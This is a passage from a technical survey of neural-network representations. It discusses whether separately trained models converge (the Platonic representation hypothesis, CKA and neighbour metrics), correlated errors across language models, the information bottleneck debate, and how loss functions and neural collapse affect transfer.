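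If they are right, the two networks are more alike than their names suggest. But when Zhong and colleagues removed circles, only one network lost accuracy, so the two must differ in some way. Whether they count as different algorithms depends partly on how much detail a description of an algorithm has to include.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a different shape in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. These networks form a torus, the surface of a ring, which records the position of each number separately:

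$$\text{disc: }(\cos\omega a+\cos\omega b,\ \sin\omega a+\sin\omega b),\qquad \text{torus: }(\cos\omega a,\ \sin\omega a,\ \cos\omega b,\ \sin\omega b).$$

They count the disc as a flattened torus, so they place both in one family. For addition, the difference need not affect any answer. But swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves the disc unchanged, so a new final step that used only the disc would have to give the same answer for 5 − 3 and 3 − 5. A final step that used the torus could learn to give different answers.

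## Whether separately trained networks end up with the same representation

Networks that learn modular addition tend to learn representations with one of a few related shapes. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose something similar for networks that learn about the real world. They expect representations to become more alike as networks get larger and more capable, even when the networks differ in architecture, objective and training data, or when one learns from images and another from text.

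The hypothesis is about the pattern of similarities between a network's representations of different items. Two networks can use different features and still both represent a photograph of a cat as more like one of a lynx than one of a lorry. Huh and colleagues think these patterns approach a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The hypothesis is named after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

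Complete convergence would remove one source of disagreement between learners. The voting formula from the previous section implies that two networks with identical similarities would give the same answers if they also learned their final step in the same way.

### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues' first reason is that a representation useful for many tasks has to meet more requirements than one useful for a few, so fewer representations qualify. Their second is that larger networks have more capacity. If a best representation exists, two large networks are more likely to reach it, while two small ones may learn different approximations to it. Large networks can also fit the same data in more ways, which by itself would let their representations differ. The third reason is simplicity bias, which is supposed to prevent this by steering large networks towards the simplest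 fits.

Earlier results limit how far the first and third reasons apply. The 278 networks in the city experiment all learned the same seven tasks, yet their maps differed enough to affect how they generalised. Whether a function counts as simple can also depend on the architecture.

Huh and colleagues also work out an idealised case in which convergence is exact. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and has to distinguish pairs that occurred close together from random ones. With enough data and capacity, the similarity it gives to observations $a$ and $b$ becomes, up to a constant,

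$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} .$$

If $a$ and $b$ each occur 1% of the time, and occur together 0.5% of the time, they co-occur 50 times as often as they would by chance. Their similarity is the log of this ratio, $\log 50\approx3.9$. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and one description, pictures would co-occur with each other at the same rates as their descriptions do, and learners trained on either would arrive at the same similarities.

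Huh and colleagues accept that two networks cannot fully converge if their inputs contain different information. In practice, descriptions of images leave things out, and some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, are hard to put in a picture. When the researchers gave language models more detailed captions, the models' representations agreed more closely with those of image models.

### Two measures that can disagree

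Testing the hypothesis requires a way to compare representations that may have different numbers of features. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities at once. Subtract the average encoding from every item's encoding, then let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of items $i$ and $j$ in one network and $L_{ij}$ the same for the other network. Then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}} .$$

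It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a representation or rescaling it as a whole leaves it unchanged.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at which items are close. If $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in one network and $N'_k(i)$ is the same set in the other, the score for $n$ items is

$$\text{NN}_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k} .$$

Suppose three networks each encode eight things as a single number:

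| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Lynx | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Dog | 3 | 1 | 103 |
| Wolf | 4 | 4 | 104 |
| Car | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Lorry | 101 | 103 | 1 |
| Yacht | 103 | 101 | 100 |
| Cargo ship | 104 | 104 | 101 |

When each network gives each item one number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns. A and B both put the animals at one end and the vehicles at the other, and their CKA is 0.999. But A puts the cat next to the lynx, while B puts it next to the dog, the other pet. No item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the neighbour score for $k=1$ is 0. C keeps all of A's closest pairs but puts the cat and the lynx near the road vehicles, so A and C have a neighbour score of 1 and a CKA of almost exactly 0.

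Huh and colleagues mainly used neighbour scores, because CKA had shown only a very weak trend in their first attempts. They compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more of 19 test tasks had more similar representations. They then compared language models with image models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and ten neighbours per item. More capable language models agreed more with the image models, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score indicates strong or weak agreement.

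### How much agreement chance produces

For unrelated representations, the expected neighbour score is $k/(n-1)$, because each of the other $n-1$ items is equally likely to be among the $k$ closest. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance for a single comparison.

CKA has a much higher baseline. If two unrelated representations each consist of $d$ independent random numbers with equal variance, their CKA over $n$ items is about

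$$\frac{d}{n+d} .$$

When the width $d$ of two representations is large, every item in each is much more similar to itself than to any other item, and this shared pattern raises their CKA. With 1,024 items, unrelated networks would score about 0.33 if $d=512$ and 0.80 if $d=4{,}096$. Larger networks usually have wider representations, so their CKA can rise even if the representations are no more alike.

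Depth adds a second distortion, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both. They shuffle the items in one network, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they take the score $\tau$ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. An observed score $s$ then becomes

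$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

They repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 204 pairs of language and image models. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's capability (correlation 0.86). After it, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Large enough video models gave a similar result.

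Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. They also found no agreement on the exact distances between close items. Their hypothesis is weaker than the original, since networks that agreed on every distance would also agree on every neighbour. The corrected CKA showed no trend, so this test found little sign of growing agreement on the overall arrangement, but the networks may still share one.

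### Links or distances

CKA and the neighbour score differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of items, while the neighbour score covers only close ones. CKA also uses the size of each similarity, while the neighbour score uses only whether an item counts as a neighbour. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these differences on the same 204 pairs of models.

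You and colleagues also compared the networks' overall structure, ignoring distances, using minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the items. A tree for $n$ items has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that two networks have in common. After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs shared significantly more links than unrelated networks would. The score generally rose with model size, as the neighbour score did, and the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968. The researchers conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

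However, part of that match results from how the tree is constructed. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up more than half of the tree. In the example above, networks A and C share four of their seven links even though their overall arrangements are unrelated, so the tree is only a partial test of global structure.

The second half of the study gives clearer results. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight that falls as its lengths $D$ and $D'$ in the two networks diverge:

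$$w=\exp\Big(-\frac{|\log D-\log D'|}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are relative to each network's typical distances, and $\tau$ here sets how strict the comparison is. A link that is 10% longer in one network keeps 91% of its weight at $\tau=1$, 39% at $\tau=0.1$ and almost none at $\tau=0.01$.

| Strictness | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau=1$ | 85.6% | 83.0% |
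| $\tau=0.1$ | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| $\tau=0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, so the table alone is weak evidence about convergence. Larger models also lost most of their advantage over smaller ones under the stricter test, which is stronger evidence. As networks become more capable, they seem to converge on which items belong together much more than on how far apart those items are.

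Most of this work compares networks trained on different data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) instead studies models that learn to predict the same visual environment. It also reports evidence of convergence, within limits that depend on the models' architecture.

### Shared attributes, different weights

If networks agree on neighbours but not on distances, they may have learned the same attributes and given them different importance. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, develop this idea. In their model, an object's encoding is approximately a weighted sum of vectors, one for each attribute it has, plus noise:

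$$\phi(x)\approx\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{attributes of }x} m_a(x)\,v_a+\text{noise}.$$

The attributes belong to the object, so they are the same for every network, but the weights $m_a$ and the vectors $v_a$ depend on the network. If the vectors are nearly at right angles, the similarity of two objects comes mostly from the attributes they share. A cat might share five attributes with a lynx and one with a lorry. Two networks could then disagree on the exact distances and still both place the cat closer to the lynx than to the lorry. When two pairs of objects share nearly the same number of attributes, the weights can change which pair is closer, as they might for networks A and B above if A gave more weight to species and B gave more weight to being a pet.

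To test the model, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each encoding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They compared 30 representations of captioned pictures, taken from language, text, image and mixed models. The sparse features usually matched more closely than the original encodings, especially between images and text.

This fits the explanation, but their procedure also discarded features that were active on more than 10% of the items. Subtracting each model's average encoding was enough to raise agreement in every pair, so some of the gain may come from removing what most items have in common.

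Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is also how the error in an average shrinks as the number of samples grows. The largest model in their study had only 4 billion parameters. The predictions of repeated Pythia runs also differed most on rare words.

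### More alike before training

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 models, and computed CKA at the last position of each problem. Most of the results cover 14 models, which form 91 pairs.

Models had more similar representations on problems that most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. A higher score was not a sign of agreement on these problems, since CKA was slightly higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906).

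The researchers also split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first detect whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that language models read problems in a shared way but don't solve them in a shared way. That may be right, but the evidence is not strong. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the low score seems to depend on how they split the layers. When they applied one model's classifier to another model, it was right 66% of the time, only 3 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome.

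Models with random, untrained weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Similar architectures that process the same text can therefore produce a high raw CKA without any learning, so a high raw CKA between trained models is not evidence that they learned the same thing.

The chance baseline may explain part of the gap. Usama and Chang's main results use raw CKA, and chance alone would give a score of about 0.79 for 800 problems and 3,000 independent random features. If training concentrates a representation in fewer directions, it lowers this baseline, so the raw score can fall even when real agreement doesn't. But the baseline can't explain all of the gap, because the neighbour score, which has a baseline below 0.01 here, was also higher for untrained models (0.592, against 0.435 for trained ones).

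However, untrained networks may have similar representations of a text's superficial properties, such as its length or last few words, while trained networks have similar representations of its meaning. Either similarity would raise the score, so the comparison does not show that training removes shared knowledge. To find out what training adds, researchers would have to compare the networks on texts that share these superficial properties but differ in meaning, or the reverse.

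### From representations to answers

Similar representations can lead to different answers because a high similarity score still allows small differences, and a task may depend on them. Suppose networks A and B both learn that cats live indoors and wolves outdoors, and each classifies a new animal by copying its answer for the known animal with the nearest representation. A predicts that lynxes live indoors and dogs outdoors, while B predicts the opposite, even though their representations have a CKA of 0.999. Two networks with identical representations can also disagree if their final steps use different features.

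Networks can also make the same predictions from different representations. Suppose the right answer is always $x_1+x_2$, where the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. One network encodes an input as $(10x_1,\,x_2)$ and uses final weights of 0.1 and 1. The other encodes it as $(x_1,\,10x_2)$ and uses final weights of 1 and 0.1. They give the same answer to every input, but their CKA is only 0.02. The difference would matter if someone trained a new final layer on a few examples, because the first network would rely mostly on $x_1$ and the second on $x_2$.

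A transducer is a machine that takes actions as input, updates a hidden state and produces outputs. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) proves that, for some simple behaviours, two transducers can behave identically but have such different internal structures that no mapping between their states is even approximately right.

Representations do converge under stricter conditions. One example is linear transducers that are minimal, meaning that no smaller transducer produces the same behaviour. For a large set of behaviours, any other minimal transducer that behaves nearly the same way has a structure that maps onto the first one's, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Equal behaviour therefore implies similar structure only if something pushes the learner towards a minimal solution. Simplicity bias might do that,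 but nobody has shown that it makes trained networks minimal in this sense.

### Shared mistakes

Representations are an unreliable guide to answers, so it is better to compare the answers directly. Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. With four options, models that picked wrong answers independently and with equal probability would match a third of the time.

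The disagreement rate depends partly on how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Suppose each model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 120 of those are the same questions. They disagree on the 160 questions that only one of them gets wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer on 40 of the 120 they both miss, they also disagree on the other 80, for a total of 240. If they choose the same wrong answer on all 120, the total is 160.

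The models' errors were correlated, and the correlation was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. As models improve, their remaining mistakes seem to become more alike.

Usama and Chang's 2026 figures show a related pattern, although they count shared failures rather than identical wrong answers. Of the 800 problems, 201 (25%) were too hard for at least 10 of the 14 models. If each model had failed independently at its own overall rate, only about 7% of the problems would have been that hard.

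Neither result isolates the cause. Language models from different companies learn from overlapping but not identical text, and models from one developer probably share more text, as well as training methods. Some questions are harder for all models, and some wrong answers are closer to the right one, so better models may choose the same ones even if they have nothing else in common. Overlapping data does not guarantee the same answers, since small Pythia models trained on exactly the same text often chose different ones.

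Shared mistakes also limit the gain from combining models, as they did with the medical ensembles. If three models are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

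## What learners throw away, and what that costs

Two learners can also disagree because one discarded a detail that the other kept. The learner that discarded it must give the same answer to inputs that differ only in that detail.

Researchers use "compression" both for discarding information about the input and for choosing a hypothesis with a short description length. A learner can do either without the other. The rule "copy the photograph" is very short but discards nothing, while a table of arbitrary labels for a million photographs is very long but outputs only the label. Below, "compression" means input compression, which is discarding information about the input so that different inputs receive the same or nearly the same representation.

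### Counting the bits a representation keeps

Mutual information measures how much a representation $T$ reveals about an input $X$:

$$I(X;T)=H(X)-H(X\mid T).$$

$H(X)$ is the entropy of the inputs in bits, and $H(X\mid T)$ is the entropy that remains once someone knows $T$. Tegmark and Wu (2019), in *Pareto-Optimal Data Compression for Binary Classification Tasks*, note that if a learner computes $T$ from $X$ without randomness, $I(X;T)$ equals the entropy of $T$.

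Suppose there are eight equally likely objects, one for each combination of colour (red or blue), shape (ball or cube) and size (large or small). The label $Y$ depends only on colour.

| What the learner keeps | Bits about the object, $I(X;T)$ | Bits about the label, $I(T;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, shape and size | 3 | 1 |
| Colour | 1 | 1 |
| Shape | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

A representation is sufficient if it keeps everything the input reveals about the label, so that $I(T;Y)=I(X;Y)$. It is minimal sufficient if no other sufficient representation keeps fewer bits about the input. Here, a representation that keeps all three features is sufficient, but one that keeps only colour is minimal sufficient. A learner with either representation can label all eight objects correctly.

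An input often makes a label likely but not certain. Tegmark and Wu prove that a learner can then keep only the probability of each label without losing any information about the label. Two photographs that each have a 70% chance of showing a cat can share a code, however different they look.

In 1999 Tishby and colleagues proposed a way to trade the two quantities against each other, called the information bottleneck. In the form given by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, the best representation minimises

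$$I(X;T)-\beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $\beta$ is the value of a bit about the label. For the eight objects, keeping everything gives $3-\beta$, keeping colour gives $1-\beta$ and keeping nothing gives 0. Keeping everything is never best, and keeping colour beats keeping nothing when $\beta$ is above 1. If the label matched the colour only 89% of the time, colour would carry half a bit about the label, and it would be worth keeping only when $\beta$ was above 2. (The full method also allows noisy codes that keep a fraction of a bit.)

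Whether a representation is sufficient depends on which inputs occur. For the green diamonds and purple circles of the cue-conflict test, colour alone and shape alone are each minimal sufficient representations. Each keeps 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label, so the information bottleneck objective is the same for both.

### When the labels change

Suppose someone gives the two colours new names. A learner that keeps only colour needs two examples to learn them, one of each colour, while a learner that memorises whole objects needs all eight. But if the labels follow shape instead, the learner that keeps only colour stays at 50% accuracy however many examples it sees, because each colour has as many balls as cubes.

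A learner that keeps all three features does not have to memorise, though. It might let each feature vote equally, as similarity-based learners can. Suppose the first two examples are a large red ball and a small blue cube. The learners then get these shares of the eight objects right:

| Learner | Colours renamed, 2 examples | Labels follow shape, 2 examples | Labels follow shape, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
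| Keeps only colour | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Keeps everything, equal votes | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Memorises whole objects, guesses the rest | 62.5% | 62.5% | 100% |

Compression lets a learner predict new labels from fewer examples when those labels depend on information it kept. More examples don't help if the labels depend on information it discarded, because later steps cannot restore what an earlier step removed, a rule called the data processing inequality.

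### Do networks compress as they train?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that deep networks find good bottleneck representations by themselves. They trained small networks with up to seven layers of tanh units to give yes/no answers to 4,096 input patterns. Early in training, the layers gained information about the label. They then lost information about the input over a much longer phase, and ended on or very near the best trade-off that the bottleneck allows.

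Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby traced this compression to the noise in SGD. Once the training error is small, the random part of each gradient is much larger than its average, so the weights drift almost at random among settings that fit the data. They believed the resulting loss of information largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues dispute all of this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper. They used the original code to reproduce the compression phase in tanh networks. But when they replaced the tanh units with ReLU units, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same contrast.

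The explanation lies in how they and the earlier researchers measured information. To get a finite number, they sorted each tanh unit's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, and treated outputs in the same bin as identical. Saxe and colleagues worked out what this does to a single unit that multiplies a bell-curve input by a weight $w$. Here is a coarser version of their calculation, with four bins for tanh and bins of width 0.5 for ReLU:

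| Weight $w$ | Measured bits, tanh unit | Measured bits, ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 3.56 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 5.33 |

Weights tend to grow during training. As they do, the tanh outputs first spread over all four bins and then pile up near −1 and 1, so the measured information rises and then falls. ReLU outputs have no upper limit and keep spreading over more bins.

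These figures do not measure what the units discard. A tanh unit maps different inputs to different outputs, so in exact arithmetic it discards nothing at any weight. The ReLU unit discards information by turning every negative input into zero, yet its measured information never falls.

In a network without randomness, the true mutual information is usually infinite for continuous inputs, because a real number can take infinitely many bits to write down. For the 4,096 patterns, it stays at 12 bits as long as no two patterns share exactly the same code. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as either constant or infinite, so it cannot show compression. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) cites work by Goldfeld and colleagues to explain that binned estimates can instead track how tightly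 representations cluster.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether the randomness of SGD causes compression. They removed it by computing each gradient from the whole training set, and found about as much compression as before. Deep linear networks did not compress in the setting they studied, and whether a network compressed did not determine whether it generalised.

The original idea was partly right. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about that part, even though their total information about the input could still rise. This happened while the networks were fitting the data, not in a later phase. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Gabrié and colleagues that also found compression in ReLU networks on tasks with irrelevant information.

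### Networks with a finite number of codes

One way to avoid the measurement problem is to study networks in which the information is finite. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) studies fully connected hidden layers whose units output only 0 or 1. Ten such units can produce only 1,024 combinations of outputs, so researchers don't have to choose bins.

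An estimate from $N$ test cases still cannot exceed $\log_2 N$ bits. That limit is 13.3 bits for 10,000 images, but 20 binary units can carry 20 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger therefore measured only small layers, mostly of ten units or fewer. They argue that some earlier studies of binary and low-precision networks used layers too large for reliable estimates.

Compression was common across 375 networks trained on four datasets. In a large majority of experiments, the final information was at least 25% below its peak. In one network trained on handwritten digits, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, which suggests roughly one code per digit.

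But compressed representations did not consistently predict better. Nothnagel and Geiger computed the rank correlation between a layer's final information about the input and the network's accuracy. A negative value means that networks that kept less did better:

| Hidden layers | Handwritten digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 units | −0.76 | −0.36 |
| Convolutional layers, then 120, 84 and 10 units | −0.57 | −0.29 (not significant) |
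| 50, 10 and 10 units | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Narrowing to a layer of 2 to 10 units, then 10 units | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Narrowing to a layer of 2 to 10 units, then widening to 20 and ending with 10 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

In these figures, the sign of the correlation varies more with the architecture than with the dataset. Some of the positive correlations were almost inevitable. A layer of two binary units can produce only four codes, too few to distinguish ten classes, so the narrowest networks had to lose both information and accuracy.

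The negative correlations are not good evidence for compression either. In the first type of network, stronger weight decay raised the information and lowered the accuracy on handwritten digits, which could explain the correlation there. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a network can keep few bits because it has removed irrelevant detail or because it has failed to learn the task, and that the number of bits alone does not distinguish the two.

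### Compression in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in language models. They estimated how much information a model's representations contain about the current token and the next one. In OLMo2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both rose early in training. Information about the current token then slowly fell, while information about the next token held steady. A model with 1 billion parameters went through the first phase but did not then compress in the same way.

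Across 47 finished models from six families, the ratio of information about the next token to information about the current one correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (0.52). Information about the next token alone had almost no correlation with performance (0.08).

Better models also differed in what they kept. A smaller share of their information was about the current token alone, and a larger share was about that token combined with the few before it. They seem to have discarded detail about single words to make room for context.

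The evidence is correlational. The estimator works much like binning, in that it compares each representation with a set of random directions and assigns it mostly to the nearest ones. Its estimates can therefore also reflect clustering, although using the same text for every model makes comparisons between them fairer.

Researchers have not settled the dispute. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) still describes training as typically fitting followed by compression, while *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes inconsistent findings about whether the compression phase occurs to the difficulty of estimating mutual information. But the evidence counts strongly against the original explanation, because ReLU networks can generalise without measured compression, and compression can occur without the noise of SGD.

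### Nine ways to train the same classifier

Giving a network a new task is a more practical way to find out what it has discarded. Kornblith and colleagues did this when comparing loss functions. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine objectives, using ordinary (softmax) cross-entropy as the baseline.

Some of the alternatives change how the network scores the classes. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes/no question, and cosine softmax scores an image by the angle between its representation and each class's weights. Logit normalisation rescales the scores to a fixed overall size. Others add regularisation, such as a penalty on large scores or label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes.

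To test transfer, the researchers froze each network and trained only a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer, using eight other image collections. They also measured class separation,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between the representations of two images in the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs of images. If images of the same class are 0.2 apart on average and images in general are 0.8 apart, $R^2$ is 0.75. The value is 1 when all images of a class have the same representation.

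| Training objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Car models, frozen network | Car models, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.43 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Dropout before the final layer | 77.5% | 0.46 | 54.7% | 91.2% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 0.52 | 45.4% | 91.2% |
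| Extra weight decay on the final layer | 77.7% | 0.57 | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Penalty on large scores | 77.7% | 0.60 | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Cosine softmax was 0.9 points more accurate than ordinary softmax on ImageNet but 23.6 points less accurate on cars. Across the nine objectives, greater class separation went with lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). Ordinary softmax also did better on most of the collections when each new image was classified by its nearest neighbours instead of by a linear classifier.

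The objectives differ in many ways, so class separation might not be the cause. To test this, Kornblith and colleagues varied only the temperature of cosine softmax, which controls how strongly differences in angle affect the probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Two networks can be equally accurate on their original task and still have features that differ greatly in how useful they are for another.

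Retraining the whole network on the new task removed the gap on cars but not on a collection of scenes, where cosine softmax reached 56.9% and ordinary softmax 63.4%. But the average over all eight collections ranged only from 85.1% to 86.4%.

The explanation seems to be that the networks differ mainly in their late layers, which retraining changes a great deal. By the CKA measure, their representations were much alike through the first two thirds of the layers, whatever the training objective, and differed clearly only in the last third. Retraining can also draw on detail the earlier layers still hold.

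The last layer may still have contained some information about car models, despite the poor results with frozen networks. As in the earlier example of two networks that scaled the same features differently, a new classifier with limited training relies mostly on whatever the representation encodes most strongly, so shrinking a difference can have nearly the same effect as erasing it. Clustering is therefore worth measuring even if no information is lost.

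Kornblith and colleagues used moderately sized networks, pretrained only on supervised classification. They expected that larger datasets with more varied labels might weaken the trade-off. The later transfer results for Muon fit the general pattern, but they do not test the effect of the loss function.

### Neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues described an extreme form of class separation that they called neural collapse. It appears when training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training examples. In the last hidden layer, the representations of all training examples in a class converge towards a single point. The points for different classes become equally far apart, and the final layer's weights line up with them.

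With two classes, the points lie in opposite directions from their common centre. With three they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a tetrahedron. For $K$ classes, give each point distance 1 from the centre and let $q$ be the cosine of the angle between any two of them. The $K$ directions add up to zero, so

$$0=\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k\Big\|^2=K+K(K-1)\,q,\qquad q=-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

Once a network has fully collapsed, the code for a training image identifies only its class. If the label is "sports car", every sports car in the training set has the same code, so no classifier built on these codes can tell one model of car from another.

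Different loss functions can lead to this same end point. Suppose a network is flexible enough to give each training image any representation $h_i$, and training also penalises long representations. Replace the representations of the $m$ images in one class with their average $\bar h$. If $\ell$ is the loss for that class, $W$ the final layer's weights, and the loss is convex in the network's output scores, then

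$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(Wh_i)\;\ge\;\ell(W\bar h),\qquad \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|h_i\|^2\;\ge\;\|\bar h\|^2 .$$

Averaging therefore never increases the loss, and it lowers the penalty unless the representations were already identical. The best solution gives every image in a class the same code. The argument covers cross-entropy, label smoothing and squared error alike, because all of them are convex in the scores. (It does not explain the equal angles, which need a longer proof.)

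In practice, the nine objectives differed widely in how close they came to this end point, with class separation ranging from 0.35 to 0.85. Training can stop long before it gets there, and a real network cannot give every image the best possible code. With ordinary softmax, class separation even peaked early in training and then fell.

Collapse also concerns only the training images, so two collapsed networks can still put the same new photograph in different classes.

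### Does discarding information make solutions flatter?

Hebbar (2022) proposed in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* that networks which discard information end up in flatter minima. If training favours flat minima, it would then also favour compression.

Take a network with $N$ weights that fits $k$ training examples perfectly under squared loss. For each example $i$, let $g_i$ list the slope of the network's output with respect to every weight. The matrix of curvatures at this solution is

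$$2\sum_{i=1}^{k}g_i\,g_i^{\top}.$$

The loss is flat, at least to second order, in any direction at right angles to all the $g_i$. There are $N-r$ independent flat directions, where $r$ is the number of independent lists among the $g_i$. Since $r$ cannot exceed $k$, there are at least $N-k$ such directions, and more if some lists are combinations of others.

Suppose one layer gives several examples the same code. The later layers then process those examples identically, so the examples have equal slopes for all the later weights. Their lists of slopes can differ only in the entries for the earlier weights, which makes it more likely that some lists are combinations of others.

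A small example shows that the link is loose. Let colour be $c=1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, and shape be $s=1$ for a ball and $-1$ for a cube. A network with four weights, $a$, $b$, $d$ and $v$, has to output 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones. Its hidden unit is either $z$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, where $z=ac+bs+d$, and its output is $v$ times the hidden unit.

| Hidden unit | Weights $(a,b,d,v)$ | Code for red, blue | Independent lists | Flat directions |
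|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (1, 0, 1, ½) | 2, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| ReLU | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |

The hidden unit in each network keeps colour and discards shape, and both networks give the same answers for all four combinations of colour and shape. But the ReLU network has an extra flat direction, because its unit switches off for blue objects, which makes all their slopes zero. Since both networks discard the same information, the extra flatness comes from how the ReLU network discards it. Hebbar had noted that ReLU units strengthen the effect.

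Hebbar's own experiments gave the proposal little support. In networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, the number of flat directions was a poor predictor of which solution training would find. Adding weights made training less likely to reach a solution with extra flat directions. Commenters pointed out that counting exactly flat directions ignores how steep the others are, and that "inputs the network cannot distinguish" nearly restates the mathematical condition instead of explaining it. Hebbar later stopped considering the exact claim relevant to practical networks, though an approximate form might still hold.

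### Irrelevant to which task?

In the bottleneck formula, a detail is irrelevant only with respect to a particular label, $Y$. The eight objects' labels depend on colour, so size is irrelevant to those labels. A learner that ignores size will also do well on a medium-sized red ball, which a learner that memorises whole objects has never seen.

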